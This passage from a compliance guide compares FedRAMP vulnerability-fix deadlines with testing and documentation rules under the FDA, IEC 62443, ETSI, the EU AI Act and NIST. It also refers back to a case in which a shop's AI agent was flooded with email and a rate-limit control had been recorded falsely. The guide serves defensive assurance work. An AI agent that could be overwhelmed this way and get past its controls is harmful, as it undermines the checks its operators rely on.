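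This rule would have covered the shop's false entry for C6, the rate limit, even if nobody had flooded the agent with email. A cloud company would have to check its machines at least every three days in one class of the new certification, and every month on the older route. It would have to check everything else, such as written procedures, every three months.

The recommended deadlines for dealing with a flaw depend on how much it could damage agencies, whether an attacker could reach it from the internet, and whether someone is likely to exploit it. In Class C, the second most demanding class, a company should at least reduce the worst kind of flaw within two days. It has 48 days for the least serious kind that has a deadline, if the flaw is reachable and exploitable. The shop gave its head of finance 15 days to fix the refund rule. That would meet the 16-day limit for a flaw with the second-lowest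 of the four damage ratings, but it would be too slow for anything worse.

FedRAMP recommends that companies not weaken a system's security to make scanning or assessment easier, though following this advice could make a test less informative. A cloud company that wants to test its controls one at a time, as the shop did, should switch them off only in a copy outside its certified service.

In a May preview of its rules, FedRAMP described a shift in assessors' work from reviewing static documents towards checking processes and outcomes. Assessors may therefore give less weight to a signed penetration test report than to a log from last week showing that the tested control still works.

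### Documents to have ready

A company that answers to several of these bodies can keep one coverage table and use it to produce what each of them needs. The table below lists the documents an assessor would probably ask for. Some are explicit requirements, and others are the usual way to show that the company met a requirement.

| Text | Whom it binds | Link from threat model to test | Documents |
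|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Nobody; section 524B binds makers of cyber devices | Recommended | Threat model, risk assessment, links to tests, evidence for each control, original penetration test report, reasons for postponed fixes |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Suppliers that claim to follow it or must do so by contract or law | Required by SVV-2 | Threat model, mitigation test results, penetration test report, proof of testers' independence |
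| ETSI EN 304 223 | Companies that adopt it or must do so by contract | Not required | Threat analysis, results of tests before deployment, results of new tests after major updates |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risks must guide testing; no threat model required | Risk management records, thresholds set in advance, signed test reports, description of security measures |
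| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Not required | Records of adversarial testing and of the resulting changes |
| NIST CA-8 | Federal agencies, for high-impact systems | Not required | Chosen systems and test frequency, rules of engagement, test report |
| FedRAMP vulnerability rules | Certified cloud companies, from 7 December 2026 | Not required, but controls must match their descriptions | Security Decision Record, results of regular checks, record of each vulnerability and its fix |
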